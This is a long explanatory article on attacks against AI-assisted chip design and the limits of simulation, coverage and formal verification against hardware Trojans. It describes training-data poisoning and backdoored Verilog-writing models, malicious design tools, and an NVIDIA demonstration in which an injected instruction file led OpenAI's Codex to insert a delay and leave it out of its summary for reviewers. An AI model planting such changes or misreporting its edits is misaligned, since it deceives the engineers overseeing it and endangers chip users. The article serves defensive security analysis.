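# Attacks on AI-driven chip design that get past verification, and the defences against them

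## How chips are designed and checked, and what AI now does in the process

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries anywhere from a few transistors to hundreds of billions. Engineers describe the circuit in a language that looks much like a programming language, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the description, in stages, into the pattern that a factory prints. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have used AI for more and more of this work. Language models write circuit descriptions and the tests for them, and other learning systems arrange the parts on the silicon. An attacker who can influence such a system may be able to insert a deliberate flaw into a chip, but the flawed design must still pass the checks between the first line of code and the finished chip.

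### A counter, from specification to silicon

Take a four-bit counter, one of the smallest useful blocks on any chip. Its specification fits in a sentence: at each tick of the clock, return to zero if the reset input is on; otherwise add one if the enable input is on, wrapping round from 15 to 0. An engineer turns this into RTL (register-transfer level), a description of the circuit as registers, which hold values between ticks, and the logic between them, which works out the next values. Most engineers write RTL in Verilog or a relative of it. The counter needs one four-bit register, *q*, and this logic:

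$$q_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if reset is on} \\ (q_t + 1) \bmod 16 & \text{if reset is off and enable is on} \\ q_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Three checks apply at this stage. A lint tool compares the code with a list of coding rules and flags violations, such as assigning a four-bit value to a three-bit register. Simulation uses a testbench, which is code that feeds inputs to the design and compares its outputs with the expected ones. For this counter, the testbench can try all 64 combinations of the 16 stored values and the four settings of the two inputs. Testing every case quickly becomes impractical as blocks grow. A 64-bit counter running at a billion ticks a second would take about 585 years to pass through all its values, and a simulator runs far slower.

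Formal verification avoids the problem by proving properties of the design. The engineer writes an assertion, a formal statement of something the design must always or never do, and a tool checks whether the RTL satisfies it in every state the circuit can reach, under stated assumptions. A sensible assertion for the counter would be "If reset is on at one tick, the count is zero at the next", though a counter stuck at zero would also satisfy it.

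Next, a synthesis tool converts the RTL into a netlist, the list of gates and connections that implements it. In this example, the netlist has four flip-flops (one-bit storage cells) and roughly a dozen gates. Equivalence checking then compares the netlist with the RTL and proves that the two compute the same function.

Placement and routing software produces the layout by positioning each gate and drawing the wires. Design-rule checking compares the drawn shapes with the factory's limits on widths and spacings. A layout-versus-schematic check works out which circuit the shapes form and compares it with the netlist. Static timing analysis compares the time a signal needs to travel each path with the time between clock ticks. Sign-off is the final round of such checks, and tape-out is the release of the layout to the factory.

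After the factory makes the chip, engineers test whether each copy matches the design. To allow this, they add wiring during design that links the flip-flops into a chain, through which test equipment can load any value. The tester loads 7 into the counter, pulses the clock once, reads the result and compares it with the 8 expected from the netlist. Many manufacturers add a system-level test. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Electronic Design Automation (EDA)* (Xu, Schwachhofer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a smartphone chip. Engineers mount it on a board that resembles a phone, start Android, open apps, take a call, and compare the chip's behaviour with normal operation. This catches defects that appear only at a certain temperature or power draw.

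The netlist has to match the RTL, the layout has to match the netlist, and the finished chip has to match the behaviour predicted from the netlist. If someone changes the counter's RTL before synthesis, each of these checks will confirm that the change reached the silicon intact. Only checks on the RTL itself can catch the change, and they depend on a testbench and assertions that a person or an AI model has to write.

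### Hardware Trojans, and the trouble with repairing silicon

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate malicious change to a circuit. It usually stays dormant until a rare condition, called the trigger, occurs, and the harm it then does is called the payload. Suppose the counter limits how many wrong passwords a device accepts. A Trojan might let it count correctly through every ordinary test and stop it only after a trigger event that testers have no reason to produce, which would give an attacker unlimited guesses. Other payloads leak a secret key or shut the chip down. In work on AI models, "trigger" also means wording in a request that makes a tampered model produce malicious output.

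A Trojan is deliberate and a bug is not, but a netlist doesn't show whether a flaw was deliberate. Both present the same repair problem because after a chip ships, "you can't change the transistors", as Simon Moore, a professor of computer engineering at Cambridge, said in Tom's Hardware's *AI's chipmaking frontier may face patent infringement hurdles*. To remove a flaw from the circuit, the company must correct the design, repeat the checks, pay for new masks (the stencils from which the factory prints the layers) and wait months for new wafers. Chips already in customers' hands keep the flaw unless the company replaces them. In the winter of 1994–95, Intel set aside $475 million, largely to replace Pentium processors that got some divisions slightly wrong because a few entries were missing from a lookup table.

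Software can work around some hardware flaws. Firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, can avoid a faulty block or switch off a feature if the designers included a way to do so. Many processors also translate complicated instructions into simpler internal steps through microcode, a layer that the manufacturer can update in the field. After researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks in 2018, Intel used microcode updates to give operating systems new controls over how the processor predicts upcoming instructions, though using them slowed the processor somewhat. But an update can only use what is already built into the chip. The password counter is fixed logic, so microcode cannot change it. At best, firmware could keep its own count and ignore the hardware's, but only if somebody had already found the Trojan.

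### Language models, and the agents built on them

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Verilog is text, so a model trained on enough of it can write it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised collection. Xu and colleagues trace the first attempt to apply a language model to hardware design to 2020, when researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on textbook-style Verilog exercises. The resulting model, DAVE, handled similar exercises but struggled with anything more open-ended. VeriGen followed, fine-tuned on textbooks and a large amount of Verilog from the public code site GitHub, and its best model came close to the performance of the much larger GPT-4. Anyone can post code to GitHub, so strangers can influence the data used to train models this way.

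In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and shifts towards actions that score well. Google's AlphaChip learned to place blocks on a chip this way, with higher scores for shorter wires and less congestion. Zang, Song and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* that AlphaChip has contributed to chips that went into production.

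Models that write Verilog are usually measured by pass@1, the share of benchmark problems for which the first generated answer passes the tests. Zang and colleagues put GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at about 63% on VerilogEval, the best-known benchmark. They add that the benchmark's problems are small single modules, which makes them a poor guide to industrial work. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) cites measurements suggesting that most commercial models had been trained on nearly all of the standard benchmarks, so a high score may partly reflect memorisation.

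Most of these systems no longer stop at their first answer. A design agent is a language model that plans steps, runs EDA tools and revises a design from their reports. Given the counter's specification, an agent writes a Verilog module and runs the compiler, which stops at line 9 because the code uses an undeclared signal. The error message goes back into the model's input, and the model adds the declaration. The code now compiles, so the agent runs the simulator with the testbench. The count goes from 7 to 0, but the log shows an expected value of 8. The model finds from the log that it gave the register three bits where it needed four, widens it and runs the simulation again. No mismatches remain, so the agent stops. Zang and colleagues describe this as two loops, a fast inner one that fixes syntax errors using compiler messages and a slow outer one that corrects behaviour using simulation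 or formal proof.

The loop took a few years to reach that form. In Chip-Chat, a 2023 experiment, GPT-4 wrote all the Verilog for an eight-bit processor that was then manufactured and worked, but an experienced designer steered the conversation throughout. In a later, stricter procedure, ChatGPT wrote both a design and its testbench, and a person stepped in only after repeated failures. With GPT-4, half the runs on eight simple designs needed no human feedback, but the generated testbenches exercised too little of the designs. AutoChip, which removed the person from the loop, therefore required the user to supply a good testbench. In each round, it asked the model for *k* candidates, ranked them by the share of test cases they passed, and built the next round on the best one, for up to *d* rounds. Xu and colleagues recount that, of the four commercial models AutoChip's developers tried, only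 GPT-4o gained much from the error reports; for the others, drawing more candidates was just as useful.

In all these versions, the work is finished when it passes the tests. Zang and colleagues base their case for agents on this. They concede that language models are probabilistic and that chip design has no tolerance for error. But they reply that the model only makes proposals, and that nothing goes forward until it passes deterministic checks by the compiler, the timing analyser and the layout tools. This is a good reply to worries about random mistakes, but it is weaker against an adversary, who can look for flaws that the tools were never set up to detect.

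Models are now used to check chips as well. Xu and colleagues list systems that derive assertions from a specification, refine them with feedback from a formal tool, or run the whole flow from RTL to layout from written commands. For system-level test, they had a fine-tuned Code Llama write C programs to maximise a processor's power draw, since heavy load exposes marginal defects. The best of the 2,021 programs produced in 24 hours made the processor draw 5.042 watts. Genetic programming, an older search method, reached 5.682 watts in 39 hours, but with low-level code unlike anything a customer would run.

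### Adoption by late 2026

In December 2025, Zang and colleagues wrote that no agent built on a language model had taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out without human involvement. Pages that vendors published over the following year do not contradict this, but they show agents moving from research prototypes into the tools that chip companies buy.

In March 2026 Synopsys, one of the two largest EDA suppliers, announced a group of agents that write RTL from a natural-language or formal specification, run lint, generate testbenches for individual units and repeat verification until the design meets its targets. In July Synopsys and Nvidia presented an "orchestrator" agent that breaks verification goals into tasks and passes them to specialised agents over long runs. The same week Synopsys reported that a debugging workflow developed with Microsoft had cut cycle time by up to 40% in initial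 results, and named AMD as a user of the joint workflows. The AgentEngineer suite followed in September, covering work from verification through layout to manufacturing preparation. Synopsys reported more than 50 customer engagements at that point and planned general availability for the end of 2026.

The performance figures need careful reading. The headline figure, verification closure up to 50 times faster, comes from the July work with Nvidia and is measured against Synopsys's own workflow without the agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. Fujitsu was the only named customer to give a figure, a 10–30% productivity gain in writing RTL code, which it credited partly to generated assertions. Intel, MediaTek and Samsung endorsed the technology without giving numbers. The way the verification agent handles bugs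 matters more for security, because a tool that customers buy to check the design also edits it. A root-cause agent reads the logs, groups the errors, forms a hypothesis and inspects the signal waveforms to confirm it. The agent then rewrites parts of the RTL to prove the fix.

Cadence, the other large supplier, announced in June that its ChipStack agent had reached "Level-5 autonomy". According to Express Computer's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design*, the company expects the agent to cut a typical five-week verification loop at Nvidia to less than a day. Synopsys also labels its agents Level 5, but each vendor wrote its own scale. The scale of Zang and colleagues stops at level 4, a system that runs the full flow with no human intervention. It is therefore hard to tell from the labels whether a person reviews the result.

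On September 14, 2026, the start-up Cognichip released ACI Enterprise, a platform with its own models for chip design, and named the chipmakers Renesas and SiTime as adopters among more than 40 engagements. The platform generates specifications and RTL, then the verification plan and the testbenches, so a single supplier's models can write the circuit, the plan for testing it and the tests. In Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*, Cognichip's chief product officer, Stelios Diamantidis, called the system "self-verified" and said the company wants designers to design while the system checks its own work.

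OpenAI's account of its first chip, Jalapeño, is the most detailed public account of AI's use in designing a finished chip. OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño on June 24, 2026, and said it had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with OpenAI's models speeding up "parts of the design and optimization process". In August, OpenAI added that AI had explored implementations and shortened the design, measurement and verification loops. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026), the nine months cover only the work from the first RTL to tape-out, and the whole project took just under 20 months from the initial architecture to the first chip. OpenAI designed the system, and Broadcom worked mainly on physical design and manufacturing.

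Much of the AI work went through XLS, an open-source tool that turns code closer to ordinary programming into Verilog, so the models could read and change a familiar kind of text. Engineers began with o3, a model from 2025, and ended with internal models, some specialised in chip design. By the end, OpenAI said, precursors of GPT-6 Astra could work on Verilog directly and were close to operating some design tools on their own. AI-guided optimisation also made certain matrix-multiplication units 10% smaller in area than a human-optimised version. OpenAI has not disclosed which model did which task, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the final RTL AI wrote. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes overnight runs in which AI read the logs, worked out the bugs and adjusted tool settings, but rejects the idea that this is autonomous chip design. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research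 firm that ran its own benchmark on the chip in OpenAI's lab, accepts that AI sped up the work but also credits a large budget, a strong team and pragmatic design choices.

### What people still approve

Engineers still make most architectural decisions. Moore told Tom's Hardware that most manufacturers won't let AI make these decisions because they are so hard to undo later. Cognichip's system develops and evaluates several architectures, and engineers choose one. Moore had no reservations about AI writing tests, because established tools can measure whether a test improves coverage, the share of the design that the tests exercise. He estimated that testing takes more than half the effort on many chips.

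Sign-off, the final set of checks before tape-out, still runs on conventional tools. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that the Jalapeño team used the standard EDA flows for sign-off because "there's no real alternative today". These flows, which include timing and signal-integrity analysis, protect against a chip that fails to run at speed, but they do little to detect anything in the RTL that should not be there.

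When agents write RTL, build testbenches and fix bugs, human approval depends on how each customer sets up the workflow. Synopsys told Tom's Hardware that people still define the guardrails and control the crucial approval checkpoints. Teams can choose when someone inspects results, validates a decision or redirects the work, and Synopsys expects them to intervene less as their confidence grows. As of September 2026, no vendor had described when its agents stop retrying and call an engineer.

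## Who could tamper with an AI design flow, and where

Long before they used AI, chip companies typically licensed circuit blocks from other firms, ran software from a few EDA vendors and sent finished layouts to factories they didn't own. Early research on hardware Trojans concentrated on the factory, but Polian, Becker and Regazzoni argued in *Trojans in Early Design Steps* that an attacker could also attack much earlier, through a bought-in block, a design tool or even the specification. All these attacks remain possible with AI, which also lets attackers tamper with the data a model learns from, the model itself, and the files an agent reads while it works.

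In a threat model, researchers specify what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what the defender can see. A defence that works under one threat model may be useless under another.

### Malicious design tools before language models

Basu, Saeed and colleagues (2019), in *CAD-Base*, worked out what a malicious tool could do at each stage of the design flow. They described two possible motives for a toolmaker. First, EDA companies also sell circuit blocks, so a toolmaker may compete with its own customers and gain from making their chips slightly slower or less reliable. Slight damage would attract less suspicion than outright failure. Second, a government could order a toolmaker to ship software that plants backdoors in another country's chips.

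A design tool normally has no information about what a circuit is for, so the attacker needs a way to target the right circuits. An accomplice inside the design house could switch on a hidden function in the tool at the right moment. Otherwise, the tool could search each design for a recognisable pattern, such as the repeated rounds of AES, a standard encryption method.

Within this work, the research on high-level synthesis, which translates a program in C or a similar language into RTL, is closest to today's AI tools. Basu and colleagues modified Bambu, an open-source high-level synthesis tool, so that the AES circuit it generated ran only half its encryption rounds after a preset sequence of inputs. That is few enough rounds for known attacks to recover the key. This Trojan added less than 2% to the circuit's area. Equivalence checking can't catch it, because the RTL used as the reference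 already contains the Trojan. Tampering during logic synthesis, the later step that turns RTL into a netlist, is much easier to catch because the reference is still clean. Basu and colleagues therefore rated the impact of malicious high-level synthesis as high and that of malicious logic synthesis as low.

Basu and colleagues also gave a high rating to malicious verification tools, which need not change the design. A bounded model checker, a formal tool that examines a circuit's behaviour over a fixed number of clock cycles, could check fewer cycles than the user requested without reporting it. In tests on two AES circuits and an ARM Cortex-M0 processor, the checker found the planted flaws when it checked four or five cycles but missed them when it checked only three. The suggested defence is to add a flaw that shows up only in the last requested cycle and discard any tool that fails to report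 it. More generally, they advised companies to buy design tools from one vendor and verification tools from another.

They left out malware that alters an honest vendor's tools. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026) studied this case in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* by examining the outside software that design tools depend on. In Yosys, a widely used open-source synthesis tool, more than 90% of the built-in functions came from third-party libraries. Some of the tools' libraries had not been updated in more than a decade.

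Hashmat and colleagues combined known software attacks with known hardware attacks into 717 possible paths, each linking a way into the software to a kind of damage at a particular design stage. They rated 60 paths as highly feasible based on how much supporting evidence they had collected, but they did not test all 60. Hardware Trojans account for 216 of the 717 paths but none of the top 60, which consist of disruption and other tampering with the design.

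Researchers used tampered libraries to carry out three lab attacks on Yosys. The first copied the design to an outside file. It succeeded even though no path that leaks confidential data was rated in the top 60, so the ratings are a poor guide to how hard an attack is. The second made Yosys read the wrong file, and the third added an invalid component that broke the later stages. None of the three got a working Trojan past verification, because the first did not change the circuit and the other two caused failures that an engineer would notice.

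Machine learning in chip design was open to tampering before language models arrived. In *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD*, Liu, Tan and colleagues considered an insider who poisons the training data of a neural network that looks for lithographic hotspots (places in a layout that are likely to print badly) so that it misses some of them.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker may want to leak secrets, disable the chip, change what it computes or make it perform badly. The goal largely determines which checks the attack must get past.

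A Trojan can leak data without changing the circuit's normal behaviour. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses one that copies a module's input into an extra register. The module's outputs don't change, so the design passes every test in its testbench. The attacker still has to get the data out, for example by measuring the chip's power use, which usually requires access to the device.

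A Trojan that disables the chip or changes its results needs a trigger in the circuit to get past the testbench, but an attack that only degrades performance does not. Knechtel and colleagues describe a poisoned model that replaces a fast adder with a slow one. Both adders give the same sums, so simulation and equivalence checking accept either. Timing analysis may reveal a slow path, but an engineer could easily attribute it to a mediocre design. Such an attack suits the competitor that Basu and colleagues had in mind, while a government is more likely to want a backdoor.

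### How the threat models compare

Yang and colleagues assume an outsider who can add harmful examples to a model's training data, typically 1–5% of it, but who has no control over the model's architecture, training or deployment. The user gives the model *M* a specification *x* and a module header *h*, which lists the circuit's inputs and outputs. The attacker wants the model to respond to a trigger *t* as follows:

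$$M(x,h) = \begin{cases} \text{correct code} & \text{if } x \text{ does not contain } t \\ \text{malicious code} & \text{if } x \text{ contains } t \end{cases}$$

The header stays as it was, since changing it would break the testbench and expose the attack at once.

Poisoning even a few per cent of a training set can take a lot of work. RTL-Coder, a collection that Yang and colleagues used to build their defence, has about 27,000 pairs of specifications and code, so an attacker would need 270 to 1,350 poisoned pairs to make up 1–5% of a collection that size. Somebody who only posts Verilog to GitHub would also depend on the trainer to collect the files and match them with specifications that contain the trigger. Publishing a ready-made dataset would be far easier.

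The defender in this threat model can use the language model but can't see its training data or retrain it, and doesn't know the trigger. Yang and colleagues describe this as access through an inference API, the interface through which customers send requests to a hosted model. But their defence also needs to adjust the probabilities from which the model picks each piece of text, which many commercial services don't allow. The defender would have to run the model themselves or find a host that allows the change.

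In *RTLGuard*, Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026) start with a company that runs its own model. Confidentiality rules, cloud costs and delays can discourage a design house from sending its work to a large hosted model. Building a clean training set is expensive too, so the company may download a smaller model that someone else has fine-tuned and whose history it cannot check. The provider may be the attacker. The defender has the suspect model and a few trusted pairs of specifications and RTL, which are enough to retrain part of the model.

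Having the model's files also allows other inspections. Microsoft's backdoor scanner needs those files, so it doesn't work on proprietary models, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). The trusted pairs are harder to get. An established chipmaker can take them from past projects, but a start-up may have none.

Rezakhani and colleagues thus allow for a more powerful attacker than Yang and colleagues do. A malicious provider controls the whole training process, so it can poison more than a few per cent of the data. It could also leave the data alone and edit the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes how a Microsoft researcher planted a backdoor this way. The *RTLGuard* threat model still assumes that the attacker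 poisons the fine-tuning data, so it is unclear how well the defence would work against a provider that edits the weights.

The supplier of a circuit block can tamper with it without using AI. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) explains that a single processor can contain blocks from companies the buyer never deals with directly. The supplier writes the block and may also supply its tests. The buyer can inspect the RTL only if the supplier delivers it in readable form, and many suppliers encrypt it. A contractor with write access to the buyer's own RTL can do similar damage, but the buyer can read that code and see who changed it.

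*HarmChip* (2026) describes a different attacker, a rogue designer or outside user who disguises a malicious change as a routine request to an AI design tool. A rogue designer can already edit the design, so the tool mainly adds skill. That could matter, because Knechtel and colleagues report a competition in which people with little hardware expertise inserted serious Trojans with AI help. It is less clear how the outside user poses a threat, because the model writes code for that user's own project, and the user still needs a way to get it into another company's chip.

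The chip literature does little more than list the dangers involving the files that a design agent uses. Zang and colleagues name malicious rule files for design-rule checking and scripts injected into tools, but don't say who the attacker is or what access the attack requires. A malicious rule file changes what the design-rule check looks for, so it doesn't have to get past the check. Basu and colleagues' dishonest model checker works in much the same way.

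The closest formal threat models come from work on software agents. In *AgentShield* (2026), the attacker can hide instructions in any data the agent reads, but cannot change the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions), its code or the user's task. The attacker in *AgentBouncer* (2026) can also supply a tool that does something other than its description, or leave malicious scripts where the agent will run them during normal work, such as testing. *AgentBouncer* assumes that the model's provider and the software around the model are trustworthy, which excludes the untrustworthy supplier that Rezakhani and colleagues worry about.

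*AgentShield* checks each tool the agent calls and the values it passes, while *AgentBouncer* checks system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file. Both defences make sense against data theft, but a harmful RTL edit is harder to spot this way because a design agent routinely edits RTL, and the call that saves a Trojan may look just like the call that saves a bug fix.

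The table sets these models side by side. Where a source leaves an assumption unstated, the entry gives what its scenario implies.

| Attacker | Access | Knowledge | Aim | First check to pass | What the defender can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who poisons training data (Yang and colleagues) | 1–5% of the training data | The trigger, but not what users will request | Leak data covertly | Testbench | Outputs and the probabilities behind them |
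| Supplier of a backdoored model (Rezakhani and colleagues) | Fine-tuning data, possibly the whole model | The model and its trigger | Malicious, insecure or slow circuits | Simulation and human review | Model files and a few trusted designs |
| Block supplier or contractor (Help Net Security) | RTL of one or more blocks | Those blocks in full, the rest of the chip in part | Leak a key, in the planted example | The buyer's tests | RTL, if readable |
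| Toolmaker (Basu and colleagues) | The tool's code | The tool, and patterns that identify a target | Backdoors or poor performance | The next tool in the flow | The tool's output |
| Rogue designer (*HarmChip*) | An AI assistant and the design | The design, probably its tests too | Any of the four | The assistant's safety filter, then the testbench | Requests, replies and RTL |
| Someone who corrupts an agent's files (*AgentShield*, *AgentBouncer*) | Documents, scripts or added tools | What the agent will read or run | Steal data or take control; in a chip flow, also alter RTL | The agent's own resistance, then a monitor | Tool calls or system calls |

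### What AI adds

A sceptic could reply that most of these attackers need the same initial access as before. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious software library, built by the company's security team, that rewrote the instruction file of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agent then added a delay to a program and left the change out of its summary for reviewers. OpenAI gave roughly the sceptic's answer, concluding that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised library.

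An agent makes an attacker's existing access more useful, although OpenAI is right that it gives the attacker no new access, since a malicious library can already run code. The malicious tools that Basu and colleagues described needed an accomplice or a built-in pattern to recognise their target. An agent can read an unfamiliar design, find the part that handles passwords and write a change in the style of the surrounding code. It may also write the summary that a busy engineer reads instead of the code.

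Permissions do little to prevent this. Venkatesan says in *Agentic AI Raises Security Challenges in Chip Design* that current systems give an agent the same access as the person using it. This keeps the agent out of other teams' files, but an engineer who writes RTL needs permission to change it, so the agent gets that permission too.

AI also moves the danger towards the start of the design flow. A language model that writes RTL sits at much the same point in the flow as Basu and colleagues' malicious high-level synthesis tool, and equivalence checking is no better at catching its mistakes. Its output is harder to check in one respect, because engineers can't run an English specification as they can a C program and compare the results with the circuit's, which Basu and colleagues did with 20 random inputs for each design. A person or a model first has to turn the specification into tests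 and assertions, and may leave something out. Existing simulators, formal tools and layout checkers still examine what the agents of Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens propose, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026). However, the simulators and formal tools can only work from those tests and assertions.

AI design flows also let one attacker reach more victims. A rogue contractor can reach one company's designs, while a poisoned dataset can end up in several models and a backdoored model in many design houses. But the wider attack is harder to target, because an outsider who poisons public data can't know who will use the model or whether anyone will ever type the trigger. The old advice to split design and verification between vendors also becomes harder to follow, because two vendors' models may have been trained on the same public Verilog,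 and some platforms now generate the circuit and its tests together.

### The record of real incidents

No documented case of real tampering with an AI design flow has turned up in news coverage up to December 2026. This finding doesn't cover ordinary break-ins at companies that sell design tools, where a thief or saboteur could do damage without touching any AI.

The known cases are demonstrations. Help Net Security describes an AI assistant that found a key-leaking Trojan in an encryption circuit, but the researchers testing it had designed and planted the Trojan. Hashmat and colleagues ran their attacks in a controlled lab, and NVIDIA's compromised library was part of a simulated project.

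The lack of known victims is only weak evidence of safety. A dormant Trojan causes no visible symptoms, and a company that found one might not disclose it. Design agents are also so new that few chips they worked on can have reached customers.

Attackers have used the software route elsewhere. In 2024, an engineer investigating slow logins discovered a backdoor in xz-utils, a set of compression tools found on many Linux systems. A contributor had spent about two years earning the maintainers' trust before adding it. Hashmat and colleagues imitated part of that attack when they made Yosys read the wrong file.

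## What simulation, formal proof and equivalence checking can miss

A Trojan that causes no symptoms in a customer's device may also cause none at the design house. Before tape-out, engineers simulate the logic, prove properties of it and compare each version with the previous one. Passing each check shows something different, but none shows that the design contains nothing unwanted.

### Simulation and the odds of hitting a trigger

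A design passes simulation when the outputs the testbench checks match the expected values for the inputs it supplies. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Vulnerabilities Difficult To Detect In Verification Flow*, David Landoll of Siemens EDA says that simulation can only show that the inputs engineers tried didn't expose the problem. Simulation catches a Trojan only if the inputs set off its trigger and the testbench checks whatever the payload changes.

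Suppose the trigger fires when *b* bits in the circuit take one particular combination of values, and the testbench produces a fresh random combination in every clock cycle. The chance in any one cycle is $2^{-b}$, and the chance of at least one hit in *N* cycles is

$$P = 1 - (1 - 2^{-b})^N \approx 1 - e^{-N/2^b}$$

For 24 bits, the chance of a hit is about 6 in 100 million per cycle. Over 10 million cycles, $N/2^b$ is about 0.6, and the chance of at least one hit is about 45%. Reaching a 50% chance takes 11.6 million cycles, and reaching 99% takes about 77 million.

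| Trigger width | 10 million cycles | 1 billion cycles | 1 trillion cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 45% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 32 bits | 0.2% | 21% | Almost certain |
| 64 bits | 5 in 10 trillion | 5 in 100 billion | 5 in 100 million |

A simulator running at 10,000 cycles a second completes 10 million cycles in 17 minutes, which gives random testing a fair chance of activating a 24-bit trigger. For a 64-bit trigger, the same simulator would need about 40 million years to reach a 50% chance, and the finished chip, running at a billion cycles a second, would need about 400 years. The wider trigger requires only a few dozen extra gates.

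The formula assumes uniformly random bits, which real testbenches rarely supply. Engineers write directed tests for situations they consider risky, such as a full buffer or an input of all zeros, so a trigger that resembles one of these would fire early in testing. Other conditions are harder to reach than their width suggests, because they depend on internal values that the inputs control only indirectly.

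A simulation may trigger a Trojan by chance and still not detect it. If the payload sends a key out through a pin that the testbench doesn't check, and the main outputs stay correct, the simulation passes.

### What code coverage measures

Line coverage is the share of RTL lines that ran at least once during simulation. Branch coverage records whether each "if" went both ways, and toggle coverage records whether each signal took both values. For functional coverage, an engineer lists situations that matter, such as "the counter wraps round while enable is on", and the simulator records which occurred.

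Coverage can expose a Trojan by accident. Suppose an attacker adds a branch to the password counter that stops the count when the trigger fires. The tests never enter the branch, so the coverage report marks it as uncovered, and an engineer who looks into it finds code that the specification doesn't call for. Adam Sherer of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that coverage gaps can point to under-verified areas that an attacker might use.

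A high coverage score guarantees little. Coverage measures which code ran, and a testbench could run every line without checking any outputs. Line coverage can also count a line as covered when its condition has had only one outcome. For example, a line that compares 24 bits with a fixed value can run in every cycle without the values ever matching. Functional coverage includes only the situations that somebody thought to list. Large designs also contain plenty of legitimate code that tests don't reach, such as modes the product never uses. Engineers routinely exempt this code from coverage requirements, and they could exempt a Trojan's branch along with it.

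### What a formal proof covers

A proof removes the element of luck. If *D* is the design, *A* the assumptions about its surroundings and *P* the assertion, a full proof establishes that

$$\text{for every run } r \text{ of } D: \quad A(r) \Rightarrow P(r)$$

One assertion for the four-bit counter is "If reset is off and enable is on, the next count is the present count plus one, wrapping from 15 to 0". A Trojan that stops the count violates this assertion, and the tool will find the violation however rare the trigger is, without anyone having to guess the trigger. But if an engineer proves only that reset returns the count to zero, the proof will succeed even though the counter contains the Trojan.

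Information flow verification can be much better than random testing at finding Trojans. In *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification*, Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues (2018) ran a commercial Cadence tool on an AES circuit from Trust-Hub, a public collection of Trojan benchmarks. The circuit's Trojan activates after four particular 128-bit inputs arrive in the right order, which amounts to a 512-bit condition. The tool easily found the leak and showed what triggered it.

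#### Vacuous assertions

An assertion of the form "if X, then Y" passes automatically when X never happens, which verification engineers call a vacuous pass. For example, the assertion "if the count is 15 and enable is on, the next count is zero" is meant to check that a counter wraps, but a counter stuck at zero also passes because its count never reaches 15. The usual remedy is a cover statement, which makes the tool search for a run in which X happens. If the tool proves that no such run exists, the assertion's pass is vacuous.

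The risk grows when engineers, or the models that now write assertions for them, produce hundreds of assertions at a time and count the passes. In their survey *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) sensibly treat a generated property as useful only if it compiles, runs correctly and meaningfully constrains the design.

#### Assumptions that are too strong

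Without assumptions, a formal tool checks inputs that the real surroundings would never supply, and it produces many false alarms. Engineers therefore add assumptions, such as that password attempts never arrive in consecutive clock cycles because the keypad can't send them that fast. The proof then covers only runs in which attempts are spaced out. It doesn't rule out a Trojan that responds to attempts in consecutive cycles, which an attacker could trigger by replacing the keypad with a faster device.

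Assumptions can also contradict each other. If one requires reset to be on in the first cycle and another requires it to be off in every cycle, no run satisfies both, and the tool will prove anything, including that zero equals one. Engineers can check for this by asking the tool to prove something obviously false. That test misses subtler restrictions, like the one on the keypad, so a person has to compare each assumption with what the rest of the chip guarantees.

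#### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Hasan and colleagues examined one module of NVIDIA's open-source Deep Learning Accelerator, which receives configuration requests and forwards them to the accelerator's other units. Each request has 50 bits, none of which identifies the requester. Of 31 test requests, the module forwarded 30 without checking any privileges, and it also accepted the last one, which went to an unused address. An ordinary functional test would count all of this as correct, because it is a violation only once someone specifies that unauthorised requests must fail. Hasan and colleagues don't claim that the accelerator is vulnerable, because another block on the chip may filter the requests first. If so, this module is safe only if that block filters them correctly, which also has to be checked.

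This gives whoever runs the tool a lot of power. Basu and colleagues worried about an untrustworthy model checker, but a dishonest engineer using a trustworthy one could leave out an assertion or add an assumption. Landoll told Semiconductor Engineering that the only defence against such an insider would be to have a second person cross-check the work, which would double the cost.

### Where proof tools run out

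Many proofs are bounded, meaning they cover only a limited number of clock cycles, so they can miss a Trojan that acts later. Nahiyan and colleagues delayed the payload of a Trust-Hub Trojan that a tool had easily found, and the tool then missed it. The change added only 0.4% to the circuit's area.

Induction can sometimes remove the bound. The tool proves that the property holds at the start, and that whenever it holds in one cycle it holds in the next. But the second proof must cover every state in which the property holds, including states the circuit can never reach. When the proof fails in one of those, the engineer has to find and prove an extra fact that rules that state out. On a complicated block this may take weeks and may not work.

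Size is the more basic obstacle. A circuit with *n* flip-flops has up to $2^n$ states, and although modern tools reason about huge sets of states at once, they still run out of time or memory. The yearly hardware model checking competition, HWMCC (2025), gives each tool an hour on a 16-core machine with 120 GB of memory. In *EvolveGen*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used Pono, an academic model checker, to analyse the problems from the 2024 competition. For most problems, Pono either finished in under 100 seconds or had no solution after an hour. Across all the competing tools, solving time rose with the number of gates.

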